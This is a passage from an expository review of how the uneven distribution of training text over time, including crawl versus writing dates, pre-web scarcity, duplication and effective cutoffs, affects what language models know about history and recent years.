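# How the uneven spread of training text over time affects what language models believe about history and trends

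## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It gets this ability, and nearly everything it can state about the world, from its pretraining corpus, a very large body of writing that developers gather mostly from the web. Most documents in such a corpus are recent, some years are represented far more than others, and it is seldom clear from a document when it was written. What a model can state about the past, and about how fast things change, therefore depends on a sample that was not chosen to represent history.

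In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The model named Thomas Tuchel. The right answer was Luis Enrique, but the model could hardly have produced his name, since he took over in July 2023 and its training text ends in September 2022. Yet Tuchel's name was already about 21 months out of date at that cutoff. He had left the club in December 2020, and two other coaches, Mauricio Pochettino and Christophe Galtier, had followed him before the training text ended.

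Other wrong answers from the same model had different origins. It named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf held the office at the model's cutoff, but Josh Shapiro had since replaced him. The model was simply out of date, and a newer one would fix the error. For the 2026 coach of the club NK Lokomotiva, it gave a name, Bilić, that matches nobody in the recorded list of coaches. Elbadry and colleagues count this as an invention, though they acknowledge that the records could be incomplete. The Tuchel answer is more puzzling, because it was once true but newer text had already replaced it. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) ask in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* whether the model in such cases lacks the newer fact or has it but favors the older one. The problem isn't limited to old models. Phan and Nguyen (2026) found in *ViAdminShift* that most models that know about Vietnam's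 2025 merger of provinces seldom give the new province alone when a question about an old address has no date.

Researchers call a question time-sensitive when its right answer changes from year to year. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected about 20,000 such questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. One is "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?", which doesn't specify the season. What a model "believes" about such a question is shorthand for the answers it gives and the probabilities it assigns to them.

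### How a model learns from text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The models in *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), trained on news and scientific abstracts, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and split "contactless" into "contact" and "less". Years can also be split. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) points out that OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, splits "2002" into "200" and "2". These models therefore write the decade first and then the final digit.

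During pretraining the model works through the corpus and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After the words "In 1960 there", for instance, a good model puts most of the probability on "was" and "were". The training procedure then looks up the token that really came next and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, its weights, so as to make that token a little more probable. The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the loss. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next: 0.69 if p was one half, 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Over a passage of N tokens the loss is the average,

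L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before i),

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. Lazaridou and colleagues, who computed it over whole words, report a perplexity of 21.1 for one of their models on news articles from 2018 and 2019. That corresponds to an average loss of 3.05, and it means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose each word from 21 equally probable ones. Unfamiliar matter drives the figure up. In a model whose training text ended in September 2017, perplexity on the same articles was 22.5 overall, but 695 at the first appearance in an article of words that had only lately become common, among them "Novichok" and "Ardern". Low perplexity on a text is thus a rough sign that the model has seen something like it.

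The loss also explains why a model can prefer an old fact to a newer one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains the phrase "the coach of Paris Saint-Germain is" one hundred times, followed by Tuchel sixty times, Pochettino thirty times and Galtier ten times, and that nothing near the phrase indicates its date. If each name is one token, the average loss on the name is lowest, at 0.90, when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gave 0.9 to Galtier, the correct answer at the cutoff, and 0.05 to each of the others would have a loss of 2.71. Nothing in the objective favors the latest answer, and more training on the same text would only bring the model closer to the proportions. If someone asks for the coach without giving a date, the most probable reply is Tuchel.

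When the surrounding words reveal the year, a model minimizes its loss by giving each name a probability equal to its share of the sentences with the same clue. A model that has learned to use the clue can therefore give a different name for each season. How much the skew of a corpus matters depends a good deal on how often such clues appear and how well models use them.

The order of training usually doesn't indicate when a document was written, because developers shuffle the documents, and an article from 2009 may come straight after one from 2021. Lazaridou and colleagues describe the usual practice as time-agnostic. Developers split a large web crawl at random into training and evaluation sets, without regard to when each document was written. They argued for attaching timestamps to training text. Some developers train in stages, and OLMo 2 was trained on a large general web corpus before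 a smaller curated one, but the curators selected text for quality rather than date.

### Crawls, cutoffs and later training

Much of the web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and distributes them for free. Its archive now exceeds 10 petabytes. About once a month it adds a crawl snapshot, a dated collection that typically holds more than two billion pages. Filtered Common Crawl data supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that developers had used filtered versions of Common Crawl for at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023.

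A snapshot's date records when a machine fetched the pages, not when they were written. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawler ran from August 7 to August 20 and captured 2.14 billion pages. Only 0.7 billion of these were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, so about two thirds of the snapshot consists of return visits. This split does not separate new writing from old, because a familiar address, such as a newspaper's front page, may hold text written that morning, and a new address may hold a scanned pamphlet. The crawler also chooses pages partly by how close they are to the well-linked core of the web, which is not directly related to their age.

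Developers publish a reported cutoff date with a model, which *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines as the time when the developer gathered the training data. Users tend to assume that the model is informed up to that date. The paper gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022. It therefore also defines an effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches the model's knowledge, which can differ between sources within one model.

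Language models have a cutoff because retraining them is expensive. Continuing to train a finished model on new text is impractical for large models, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages what the model learned before. Major updates are therefore rare. The reported cutoff date is also inexact. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers define it differently. Some count only the pretraining corpus, although data collected later about which answers users prefer can add a little newer information. The model's release date is a safer outer limit when the weights are public, since those weights can't have been trained on text written after their release. It is less safe when users can reach the model only through a company's servers.

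That later data is used in a further phase of training. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of example requests with good responses, and it learns to treat a question as something to answer. Experimenters therefore have to prompt the two kinds of model differently. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave a base model the fragment "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in the city of" and put the same matter to its fine-tuned version as a question. Further rounds of training often follow, for example on people's preferences among answers. The data used in all this later training has its own dates, usually later than most of the corpus, and it affects whether a model answers a doubtful question, hedges or declines. A chat model's answer about time therefore reflects both the corpus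 and the later training, so an experiment on a base model comes closer to isolating the effect of the corpus.

### Three dates of a text

"Old" and "recent" are ambiguous descriptions of training text, because every page has at least three dates. For example, a magazine article about the first Moon landing might have a writing date of 2024, a crawl date of 2025, when a crawler collected it, and a subject date of 1969.

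The crawl date affects the reported cutoff and little else. The writing date determines the language and point of view. The journalist will describe the landing as having happened 55 years ago, and a reader can work out that this means 1969 only by knowing when the article was written. The article's present-tense statements, such as those about current plans to return to the Moon, apply to 2024. The subject date determines which period the article gives information about. A model can learn a good deal about 1969 from this page, but with the hindsight, emphasis and vocabulary of 2024. A newspaper from July 1969 has the same subject date but a very different character, and it enters a web corpus only if someone has digitized it and put it online.

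A corpus can contain a lot of text about a period but little written during it. Sources also differ in whether their text changes after publication. A printed book keeps its original date, and so does each article in a growing newspaper archive. Legal codes and Wikipedia articles change continually, so a corpus built from several snapshots may contain several versions of the same page, each accurate as of a different month.

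Training data contains little text about distant decades or about the last year or two before a model's cutoff. Text about distant decades is scarce because the web is young and most earlier writing stayed on paper. Text about recent events is scarce because people keep writing about an event for years, and at the cutoff they have barely begun. The older shortage covers roughly the same period from one model to the next, while the recent one moves forward with each new cutoff. The recent shortage is one likely reason models tend to answer best about a year somewhat earlier than their cutoff.

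### Three claims about what the skew does

A model trained on text spread unevenly over time might misdate events, misjudge base rates, and overestimate recent change. These errors can also have other causes. A model may get a date wrong because its sources were wrong, because it is small, or because fine-tuning taught it to guess. To attribute errors to the uneven spread of text, an experimenter has to show at least that they vary with the amount of text about each period. Changing the corpus and measuring whether the errors change would be stronger evidence.

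Uneven training text could lead a model to misdate past events, because the text mentions events far more often than it gives their dates. A 2024 article about a 1987 event may mention 2024 several times and 1987 once or never. A model that is unsure of a date is likely to guess a year that appears often in the corpus, so its errors should lean toward heavily documented years. However, a past event's date does not change. Every encyclopedia entry, timeline and anniversary piece about the Moon landing gives the same year, whenever it was written, so these texts reinforce one another, whereas statements about who coaches a football team conflict as coaches change. The skew may therefore do no harm for well-known events. If it does cause misdating, it is most likely to affect obscure events whose dates are rarely stated.

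A base rate is how often something happens in a stated population over a stated period, such as fatal accidents per million flights in a given decade. Suppose a type of factory accident happened ten times in 1975 and ten times in 2020, and a corpus has 20 documents about the earlier accidents and 2,000 about the later ones. A model that judged frequency by the number of mentions would infer a hundredfold increase where there was none. But next-token training teaches proportions within a context. If the corpus also has a hundred times as much text about 2020 in general, accidents take up the same share of the text about each year, and the apparent increase disappears. The volume of text is therefore less of a problem than changes in which accidents people choose to write about. This is a form of reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about a thing and how often it happens,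 and it can mislead within a single year as easily as across decades. Corpora also include official tables and statistical reports that give the rates directly, and a model that recalls those figures doesn't need to count mentions.

Overestimating recent change is the hardest of the three to predict, since a trend is the difference between two estimates and either may be off. Thin coverage could make earlier decades look quieter than they were. Writers of any period also focus on what is new, and the recent past has by far the most writers. Both tendencies would make recent change look larger than it was. The shortage of text from just before the cutoff has the opposite effect, because a model whose picture of the present is some years out of date will miss the latest changes, as Llama-2-7B-Chat missed two coaches. Long statistical series and ordinary histories, which compare past and present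 explicitly, could correct either error. The shape of the corpus does not determine the direction of the net effect, which has to be measured.

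## How the text in training corpora is spread over time

A crawler stores a page's address, its contents and the time of the visit, but usually not the date the text was written. The closest thing to a writing date is the Last-Modified header, an optional line from the web server giving the time the page last changed. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found it on about 17% of the pages in both a 2019 crawl snapshot and a sample from September 2023. Of the roughly 12 million dated pages in the 2023 sample, more than 10 million were dated 2023 and 1.3 million were dated earlier. Thompson also found that the header matched the crawl time to the second in 53% of cases and to within three seconds in 70%. Many servers assemble a page when a request arrives and stamp it with the current time, however old the text is. For most pages that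 have the header, it therefore only repeats the crawl date, and researchers have to estimate writing dates in other ways.

### Writing dates

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated the ages of pages in C4, a corpus of 365 million English documents that Google researchers had filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They drew a million C4 addresses at random and dated each page by when the Internet Archive, which has preserved web pages since 1996, first recorded its address. By this measure, 92% of the pages came from 2011 to 2019, and a long tail reached 10 to 20 years back from the snapshot. The Archive had no record of about a third of the addresses, and those pages may differ in age from the rest.

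The estimated dates can be too late or too early. The Archive sometimes first saves a page many months after it went online, which makes the page look newer than it is. An address can also be older than its current text, which makes the text look older than it is. The error is largest for writing that predates the web, since the method can't give any page a date before 1996. If a local history society typed up a 1954 newspaper and posted it in 2012, the method would date the text to 2012 or later. The 92% figure is based on when pages went online, so it can't be used to tell how much older writing C4 contains.

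Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, applied a similar method to other web corpora, drawing 10,000 documents from each. They used the Archive's date or the date the document entered the corpus, whichever was earlier. As of September 2023, documents from the previous five years dominated RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, and OSCAR, another large web corpus. The other corpora had a larger proportion from the early 2010s and before. Web addresses give a cruder indication of age, because older websites are more likely to have unencrypted addresses, which begin with "http" rather than "https". Consistent with the dating results, 62.5% of the addresses in C4 are encrypted, compared with 87.6% in OSCAR. Whether text counts as recent depends on when the developers collected the corpus. C4's many pages from the 2010s were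 new when Google used it, but they are now between seven and fifteen years old.

Academic papers have more reliable dates because their publication is recorded, so Elazar and colleagues could count them by year directly. They found that a noticeable fraction of the papers in S2ORC and peS2o, two English-language collections, were from before the internet. These collections are small, however, with about 60 billion and 44 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in RedPajama.

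### Crawl dates in pooled corpora

C4 comes from one snapshot, but many newer corpora combine dozens. FineWeb, an open English corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, contained 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots when *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, introduced it. According to Hugging Face's report *FineWeb*, those 96 snapshots date from 2013 onward, and there are only three from 2008 to 2012, in an older format. Pages that disappeared before regular crawling began can enter such a corpus only if someone copied them to another site.

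Pooling crawl snapshots adds unevenness unrelated to how much people wrote. According to the dataset page for Hugging Face's *fineweb*, each snapshot from 2013 to 2015 contributed between 150 million and 234 million documents. But there were two snapshots in 2013, eight in 2014 and ten in 2015, so the yearly total rose from 435 million documents to about 1.9 billion, almost entirely because of the release schedule. Xu (2025) measured a later version of FineWeb in *FineFreq*, with 110 snapshots up to mid-2025, and found the largest yearly volumes in 2017 to 2019.

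A page can't be newer than the crawl that collected it, so the text from the crawl years that contribute most to FineWeb is at least seven years old by now. Some of it is much older, because each snapshot also picks up old pages. Web corpora are recent compared with a library, since nearly everything in them went online within the last few decades, but the last two or three years aren't necessarily the best represented, and in FineWeb they are not.

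### Years that the text mentions

How often a corpus mentions each year is a rough guide to which periods its text is about. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted mentions of the years 1900 to 2100 in the training data of OLMo 2. They counted only years that followed the word "In", because a search for any four-digit number would also catch prices and part numbers. The most frequent year was 2008 in the large general web corpus and 2010 in the smaller curated one, although the training text runs to the end of 2023. In the data for supervised fine-tuning, the most frequent year was 2023.

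The most-mentioned year in the pretraining corpus is therefore 13 to 15 years earlier than the cutoff. Some of this gap may come from the phrase itself, because writers use "in 2008" when looking back on that year, whereas a reporter in 2008 would more often write "this year" or "on Tuesday". The count therefore overrepresents years that people look back on and misses much of the coverage from the time. Even so, it shows that subject dates and writing dates need not have the same distribution. A developer who knew only that most pages in a corpus were less than five years old would be wrong to conclude that most of its statements concern the last five years.

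### How much old text there is

The share of old text can be roughly estimated because several groups have recently collected such text on purpose. Talkie's developers collected 260 billion tokens of English for the language model's pretraining corpus, which stops at the end of 1930. Added to FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, that would make up 1.7% of the total. Xu counted 81 trillion English characters in the larger version of FineWeb, or about 18 trillion tokens at 4.5 characters per token, which would lower the share to 1.4%.

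Both figures are approximate. The two projects count tokens differently, talkie's developers probably didn't find everything that libraries have digitized, and FineWeb includes some old books and documents posted on ordinary websites. FineWeb's snapshots also repeat pages, so old text would make up a larger share if the duplicates were removed. These problems are unlikely to change the order of magnitude, which is one or two tokens in a hundred for everything written in English before 1931.

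The imbalance per year is far greater. If all 260 billion tokens came from the 130 years from 1801 to 1930, each year would average 2 billion. If nine tenths of FineWeb came from ten years, each of those years would average about 1.35 trillion, nearly 700 times as many. The real ratio varies widely within each period, and talkie's sources surely thin out toward 1800.

The share also depends on the corpus and the language. The same 260 billion tokens would make up a fifth of a corpus the size of RedPajama, so old English text is scarce partly because of how much web text developers choose to add. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a Polish corpus of 3.1 billion words from before 1918. Xu counted 437 billion characters of Polish in FineWeb2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb, which is about 62 billion words if each word takes seven characters, including the space after it. Old text would then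 make up about 5% of the two corpora combined, about three times its share in English.

### The gap between 1930 and the web

Talkie's corpus stops at 1930 because of copyright. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing talkie* that works from before January 1, 1931 are currently out of copyright in the United States. This cutoff moves forward by a year each January. Most books, magazines and newspapers published after the cutoff are still under copyright, and the web began to fill with text only in the 1990s. Developers can therefore freely use little text written during the roughly 65 years in between, from the Depression to shortly after the end of the Cold War.

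Some text from those years does get in through academic papers and patents. The site that supplies the most tokens to C4 is Google's patent search, where many documents were originally on paper. Developers have also used books that are still in copyright. The longest document that Elazar and colleagues found in either RedPajama or the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, is a complete modern encyclopedia of the social sciences, with 28 million tokens. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of books at 16% for GPT-3 and 4.5% for LLaMA, but these figures don't separate books by publication date. Papers and patents preserve the technical prose of the mid-century better than its letters, journalism or everyday speech.

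The gap concerns only when text was written, because the web has plenty of later text about the Second World War or the 1960s. A developer can supply far more original text from the 1920s than from the 1950s. A corpus that adds old books to a web crawl therefore has a lot of text from two periods and little from the years between them, so the amount of text written in a given period does not simply decline with distance from the present.

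### Scanning errors

Nearly all the old text comes from optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of printed pages into characters. It makes predictable mistakes, such as misspelling or skipping words. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, all but 0.71% of the tokens come from scans; the rest come from an archive of transcribed literature in modernized spelling. Dodge and colleagues found a worse case in C4, where some older foreign patents had gone through OCR and then machine translation into English.

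Scanning errors reduce what a model can learn from a given quantity of text. A misread word usually breaks into several unlikely fragments, so part of each training step goes into predicting noise. AI Beat (2026) reports that Talkie's developers compared how fast models learned from different sources in their corpus and concluded that scanned text took about three times as much compute to provide the same effective signal. If that ratio carries over to quantity, 260 billion scanned tokens are equivalent to about 87 billion clean ones, and the effective share of pre-1931 English next to FineWeb drops from 1.7% to about 0.6%.

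Filters probably reduce the amount of old text further. The rules for C4 discard any line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark and any document that a language detector gives less than a 99% probability of being English. Badly scanned pages would often fail both tests, and so might clean text in old spelling. However, scanned books usually come with a catalogue entry, so developers often know the date of their oldest text, while they have to guess the dates of ordinary web pages. Among 166,648 documents in *Wieszcz-XIX* whose identifiers contain a year, that year matched the catalogue 98.6% of the time.

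### How much the years differ from one another

The uneven supply of text would matter less if text from one year were much like text from another. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested whether it is, using three widely used corpora drawn from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (crawls from 2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (ending in 2022) and Nemotron-CC (ending in 2024). The developers of each corpus filtered pages differently, so a trend that appears in all three is unlikely to come from one filter.

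Thomas and colleagues grouped the documents by year of crawl. Over time, the median document grew longer, and text became easier to compress, which means it was more repetitive or predictable. The mix of parts of speech and topics moved further from that of 2013 almost every year. They also converted documents into embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings, and found that each year's average embedding moved almost steadily away from its 2013 position. Over roughly a decade, the total movement within a single corpus was about as large as the distance in 2013 between DCLM and Nemotron, which different teams developed, and half the distance between FineWeb and DCLM.

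Topics changed most sharply in 2017 in all three corpora because Common Crawl widened its coverage that year, adding pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two. The apparent shift in the web that year was therefore largely a change in which pages were crawled. Grouping pages by crawl date can also understate change, since every snapshot contains older pages, which blends neighboring years. Grouping them by writing date would probably show faster drift.

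In FineWeb and Nemotron, the probability that a text was machine-written, as estimated by detection software, stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and then rose sharply. Such detectors make mistakes, but the frequency of expressions typical of machine-written text, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern. Machine-written text may have sped up the drift but can't account for all of it, because the drift began years earlier. Quality filters don't easily explain it either, since average quality scores in FineWeb and DCLM hardly changed over the years.

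To find out whether the drift affects what models learn, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model on each year of each corpus. All had about 411 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and all received the same 8.2 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. They then measured each model's loss on held-out text from every year. Text from some years is harder to predict for any model, so they subtracted the loss of the model that had trained on the test year itself:

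ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where s is the training year and t the test year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained on 2014 has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2024, and the model trained on 2024 has a loss of 3.00. The excess loss is 0.10, and the older model's perplexity on the 2024 text is about 10.5% higher.

In all three corpora, excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly with the gap between them. Models also did worse when trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the reverse. Thomas and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to time running in one direction. A 2024 crawl contains pages from 2014 and many descriptions of that year, but a 2014 crawl can't contain words coined later.

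The experiment isolates differences in content, because every model received the same quantity of text. It shows that text from a decade earlier can't fully make up for a shortage of text from a given year. It didn't test the usual situation, in which one model trains on fifty times as much text from one year as from another.

Longpre and colleagues had found a similar pattern three years before with a coarser design. They regenerated C4 with crawls that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on each version. They then fine-tuned every model on five dated tasks drawn from news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on each year. Models did worse the further their pretraining corpus was from the test year, with a correlation of 0.61. Each year of mismatch lowered performance much less in pretraining than in fine-tuning, by 0.41 against 2.84 on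 their measure, but even fine-tuning on examples from the right year didn't remove the loss. The loss was again steeper when the test came after the pretraining data. Newer text was not always better, as the 2022 models did worse than earlier ones on tasks from the Obama years.

Their smallest model, with 20 million parameters, showed almost no such effect, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that it lacked the capacity to use subtle signs of when a text was written. If they are right, the age of training text should matter more for the much larger models in use today, though both experiments used far smaller ones. Longpre and colleagues also found that measured text quality declined in later versions of C4, whereas Thomas and colleagues found it steady. The two findings could both be right, because corpora such as FineWeb-Edu have already discarded the pages that score badly.

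Thomas and colleagues also asked whether developers should drop old text. They compared models trained on all FineWeb data up to a cutoff with models trained on only the last five years before it, and measured perplexity on text from the following year. The models trained on recent text usually did better on web pages and biomedical abstracts, but there was no clear difference on arXiv papers. They recommend giving older text less weight while keeping some of it. However, the test measures how well a model predicts the next year's writing, and a model could do well on it while knowing less about 1990.

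Their results on finished models are more directly relevant to what models know about the past. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 16,000 questions drawn from news articles from 2007 to 2020, without access to the articles, and both were more accurate on questions based on later articles. These years are all well before the models' release in 2026, so the trend can't come from a lack of data about the newest events. The web may hold more text about 2019 than about 2008, which would explain the trend, but the questions may also have become easier. The same models did worse on later papers in another benchmark, which asks a model to match citations to passages in scientific papers. The candidates include every work that a paper cites, so longer reference lists would make the task harder whatever the model knew.

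## Why models know best a time some years before their cutoff

The two versions of GPT-5.6 that Thomas and colleagues tested did better on news from 2020 than on news from 2007. Close to a model's cutoff, the trend usually reverses, with accuracy falling and errors on economic statistics growing as the subject date gets later. Accuracy therefore usually peaks some time before the cutoff. For Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues put the peak at 2019, roughly three years before the training text ended.

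A likely cause is the shortage of text about the years just before the cutoff. An election in November 2020 produces news reports that month, court rulings and books in 2021, and comparisons with the next election in 2024. A corpus that stops in December 2020 has only the news reports.

### How text about a year accumulates

Let g(s) be the amount of text in a corpus with writing date s, and let k(d) be the share of any year's text that is about the year d years earlier. The share about the current year is then k(0). Text from year s contributes g(s)k(s − t) about an earlier year t. Adding the contributions of every year from t up to the cutoff year C gives the model's exposure to t:

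E(t) = Σ g(s) k(s − t), summed over s from t to C.

Training data contains only one year of writing about the cutoff year. It contains two years of writing about the year before, because people wrote about that year while it was happening and again a year later. Each further step back adds another year of writing. But if the amount of writing has been growing, each step back also reduces how much people wrote about a year while it was happening, a year later, and so on.

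Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing grows by 25% a year and reaches 100 units in the cutoff year, so the four years before it, going back, have 80, 64, 51.2 and 41 units. Suppose also that 30% of each year's text is about that year, 15% about the year before, and 10%, 7% and 5% about the three years before that. The rest is about older years or no particular year.

| Subject year | Written that year | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later | 4 years later | Exposure |
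|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff year | 30 | | | | | 30 |
| 1 year before | 24 | 15 | | | | 39 |
| 2 years before | 19.2 | 12 | 10 | | | 41.2 |
| 3 years before | 15.4 | 9.6 | 8 | 7 | | 40.0 |
| 4 years before | 12.3 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 5 | 37.0 |

Of the five years, the one two years before the cutoff has the most training text written about it. The cutoff year has the least, although more of the text was written in that year than in any other. More than half of the text about the peak year was written in the two years after it.

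There is a shortcut that shows what determines the peak. Write E_a for the exposure to the year a years before the cutoff, G for the amount of text from the cutoff year and r for the growth rate. Every term in E_a, apart from the one for the cutoff year's own text, equals a term of E_(a−1) divided by 1 + r. So

E_a = E_(a−1) / (1 + r) + G k(a).

At 25% growth, each step back loses a fifth of the exposure and gains G k(a). The first step loses 6 units and gains 15, the second loses 7.8 and gains 10, and the third loses 8.2 and gains only 7, so exposure peaks two years before the cutoff. If writing grew by 50% a year, the peak would be one year before the cutoff. At 10% growth, exposure would still be rising four years back. Without growth, a step back would lose nothing, so exposure would never fall. The peak therefore moves further from the cutoff when the volume of text levels off or declines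 toward the end of a corpus. This may happen in FineWeb, where Xu found the largest yearly volumes in 2017 to 2019.

The shares k differ between kinds of text. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sampled about 500 newly published pieces from Wikipedia and the BBC and used GPT-4o to sort them by content. GPT-4o classed 97.8% of the Wikipedia text as historical, but only 8.1% of the BBC text. Nearly all the weight for news therefore falls on k(0), and a corpus of news alone would peak at or near its cutoff. Encyclopedia pages spread their weight over the whole past and move the peak earlier.

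The real shares may also shrink more slowly than the invented ones. The most-mentioned year in OLMo 2's training data is far earlier than any peak in the example, though that count is higher for years that people look back on.

### From exposure to accuracy

This matters only if a model's accuracy depends on how much text about a subject it was trained on. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured how well 36 models recognize particular people, including those credited on the technical report for the model DeepSeek-V3. Appearing in the training text was necessary for recognition but far from sufficient. People with too few mentions stayed unknown even to models whose cutoff came well after the document that named them. Comparing models with different cutoffs requires caution, because recognition rose with the cutoff for every group, even one that includes Geoffrey Hinton, who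 was famous long before any of these models existed. Newer models are more capable, or more likely to commit to an answer.

New words allow a closer test because researchers can date when each first appeared. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and phrases and dated each by the earliest use they could find. They then asked 21 models to define about 2,500 of them, all from 2020 or later, without any context. Five models that they analyzed in more detail could each define only 13 to 30% of the words from their own cutoff year.

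The shortage also affects earlier years. GPT-5.6 sol, whose training text ends in February 2026, defined 69% of the words that Kim and colleagues collected from the web for 2020, 57% of those for 2024 and 42% of those for 2025. Claude Sonnet 5, whose training text ends in January 2026, defined 58%, 30% and 26%. Nearly all the 2025 words were in circulation before either model's training text ended.

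Kim and colleagues also counted how often each word appeared in their own dated collection of Korean text. Words less than two years old at a model's cutoff had appeared in a median of 6 documents, compared with 14 for words at least five years old. Among words of similar age, models did better on those with more mentions. After controlling for mentions, accuracy still rose by about 3.5 points for each year of a word's age. This may only be because the collection is a rough stand-in for the models' real training text, which the researchers couldn't inspect.

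Interest in a yearly fact, such as who coached a team in a given season, fades. But a word that survives stays in use, so its mentions accumulate and models know it better the older it is. The Korean results therefore show the shortage of recent text clearly, but they couldn't have shown a peak in knowledge some years before the cutoff.

### Effective cutoffs

Cheng and colleagues came closest to checking the account against the training text. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest, then rescaled each model's averages to run from 0 to 1. Low perplexity is a sign of familiar text, so the month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff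 for Wikipedia.

The early open models Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, all trained on the Pile, had a sharp perplexity minimum for Wikipedia versions from March 2020. The Pile's copy of Wikipedia dates from that month, and its developers repeated it three times. RedPajama's corpus includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 and crawl snapshots up to that year, yet the model trained on it had its lowest perplexity for versions from mid-2019. A model trained only on Falcon's web corpus, which runs to February 2023, had its minimum around January 2020. The corpus's developers had excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites got in. The same pages gave different minima for different models, so the cause cannot simply be that Wikipedia pages were easier to predict in certain years.

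To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched almost 4 trillion tokens of training text for passages resembling the Wikipedia pages and matched each passage to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama, more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from before 2023, and perplexity was lowest around the months with the most copies.

Cheng and colleagues identified two reasons for this. Each new crawl snapshot includes old pages, and deduplication, the step that should remove repeated documents, misses many of them. C4's developers deleted any run of three sentences that had already appeared, but pairs of pages that differed only in their spacing still got through. Cheng and colleagues even found exact duplicates in RedPajama.

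The exposure sum can show how much such repetition might matter. Suppose that the corpus in the earlier example combines one snapshot a year, that every page stays online, and that the developers remove no duplicates. A page from the cutoff year then enters once, a page from the year before twice, and so on. Exposure becomes 30 for the cutoff year and 63, 91.6, 113.2 and 127.6 for the years before it, going backward, so it is still rising four years before the cutoff. Real corpora fall between this case and the earlier one, because many pages disappear from the web and deduplication removes many copies.

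Comparing the two versions of Pythia comes close to an experiment on the corpus. For one version, the developers deduplicated the Pile before training, which removed the deliberate repetition of its newest Wikipedia text. That version lacks the sharp minimum in March 2020, and its effective cutoff is earlier because older copies scattered across the web carry more weight.

The lag of several years did not appear in news articles. Cheng and colleagues also measured perplexity on 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's crawl data ends. Unlike a Wikipedia page, a news article has no older versions that compete with the current one, so the lag occurs in text that people revise and copy.

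Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on newer models whose reported cutoff is December 2023. The estimates were 62 and 63 months too early for the two OLMo 2 models, and 37 to 55 months too early for three Llama 3 models. Across 13 base models, including eight from the original study, the average gap was 2.71 years. The gap was only six months for the five models trained on the Pile, but averaged about four years for the other eight, which were trained mostly on web crawls.

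Individual estimates are rough. The estimates for two small Llama 3.2 models with the same reported cutoff differed by 18 months, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the minimum in perplexity can be shallow. Perplexity also measures how familiar the wording is. A model may predict the 2019 version of a city's page best and still know, from news reports, who became mayor in 2022, so testing what a model knows requires asking it questions.

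### Training in chronological order

Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, asked such questions of two models they had trained. They trained one on text in the usual random order and the other on text in order of crawl date.

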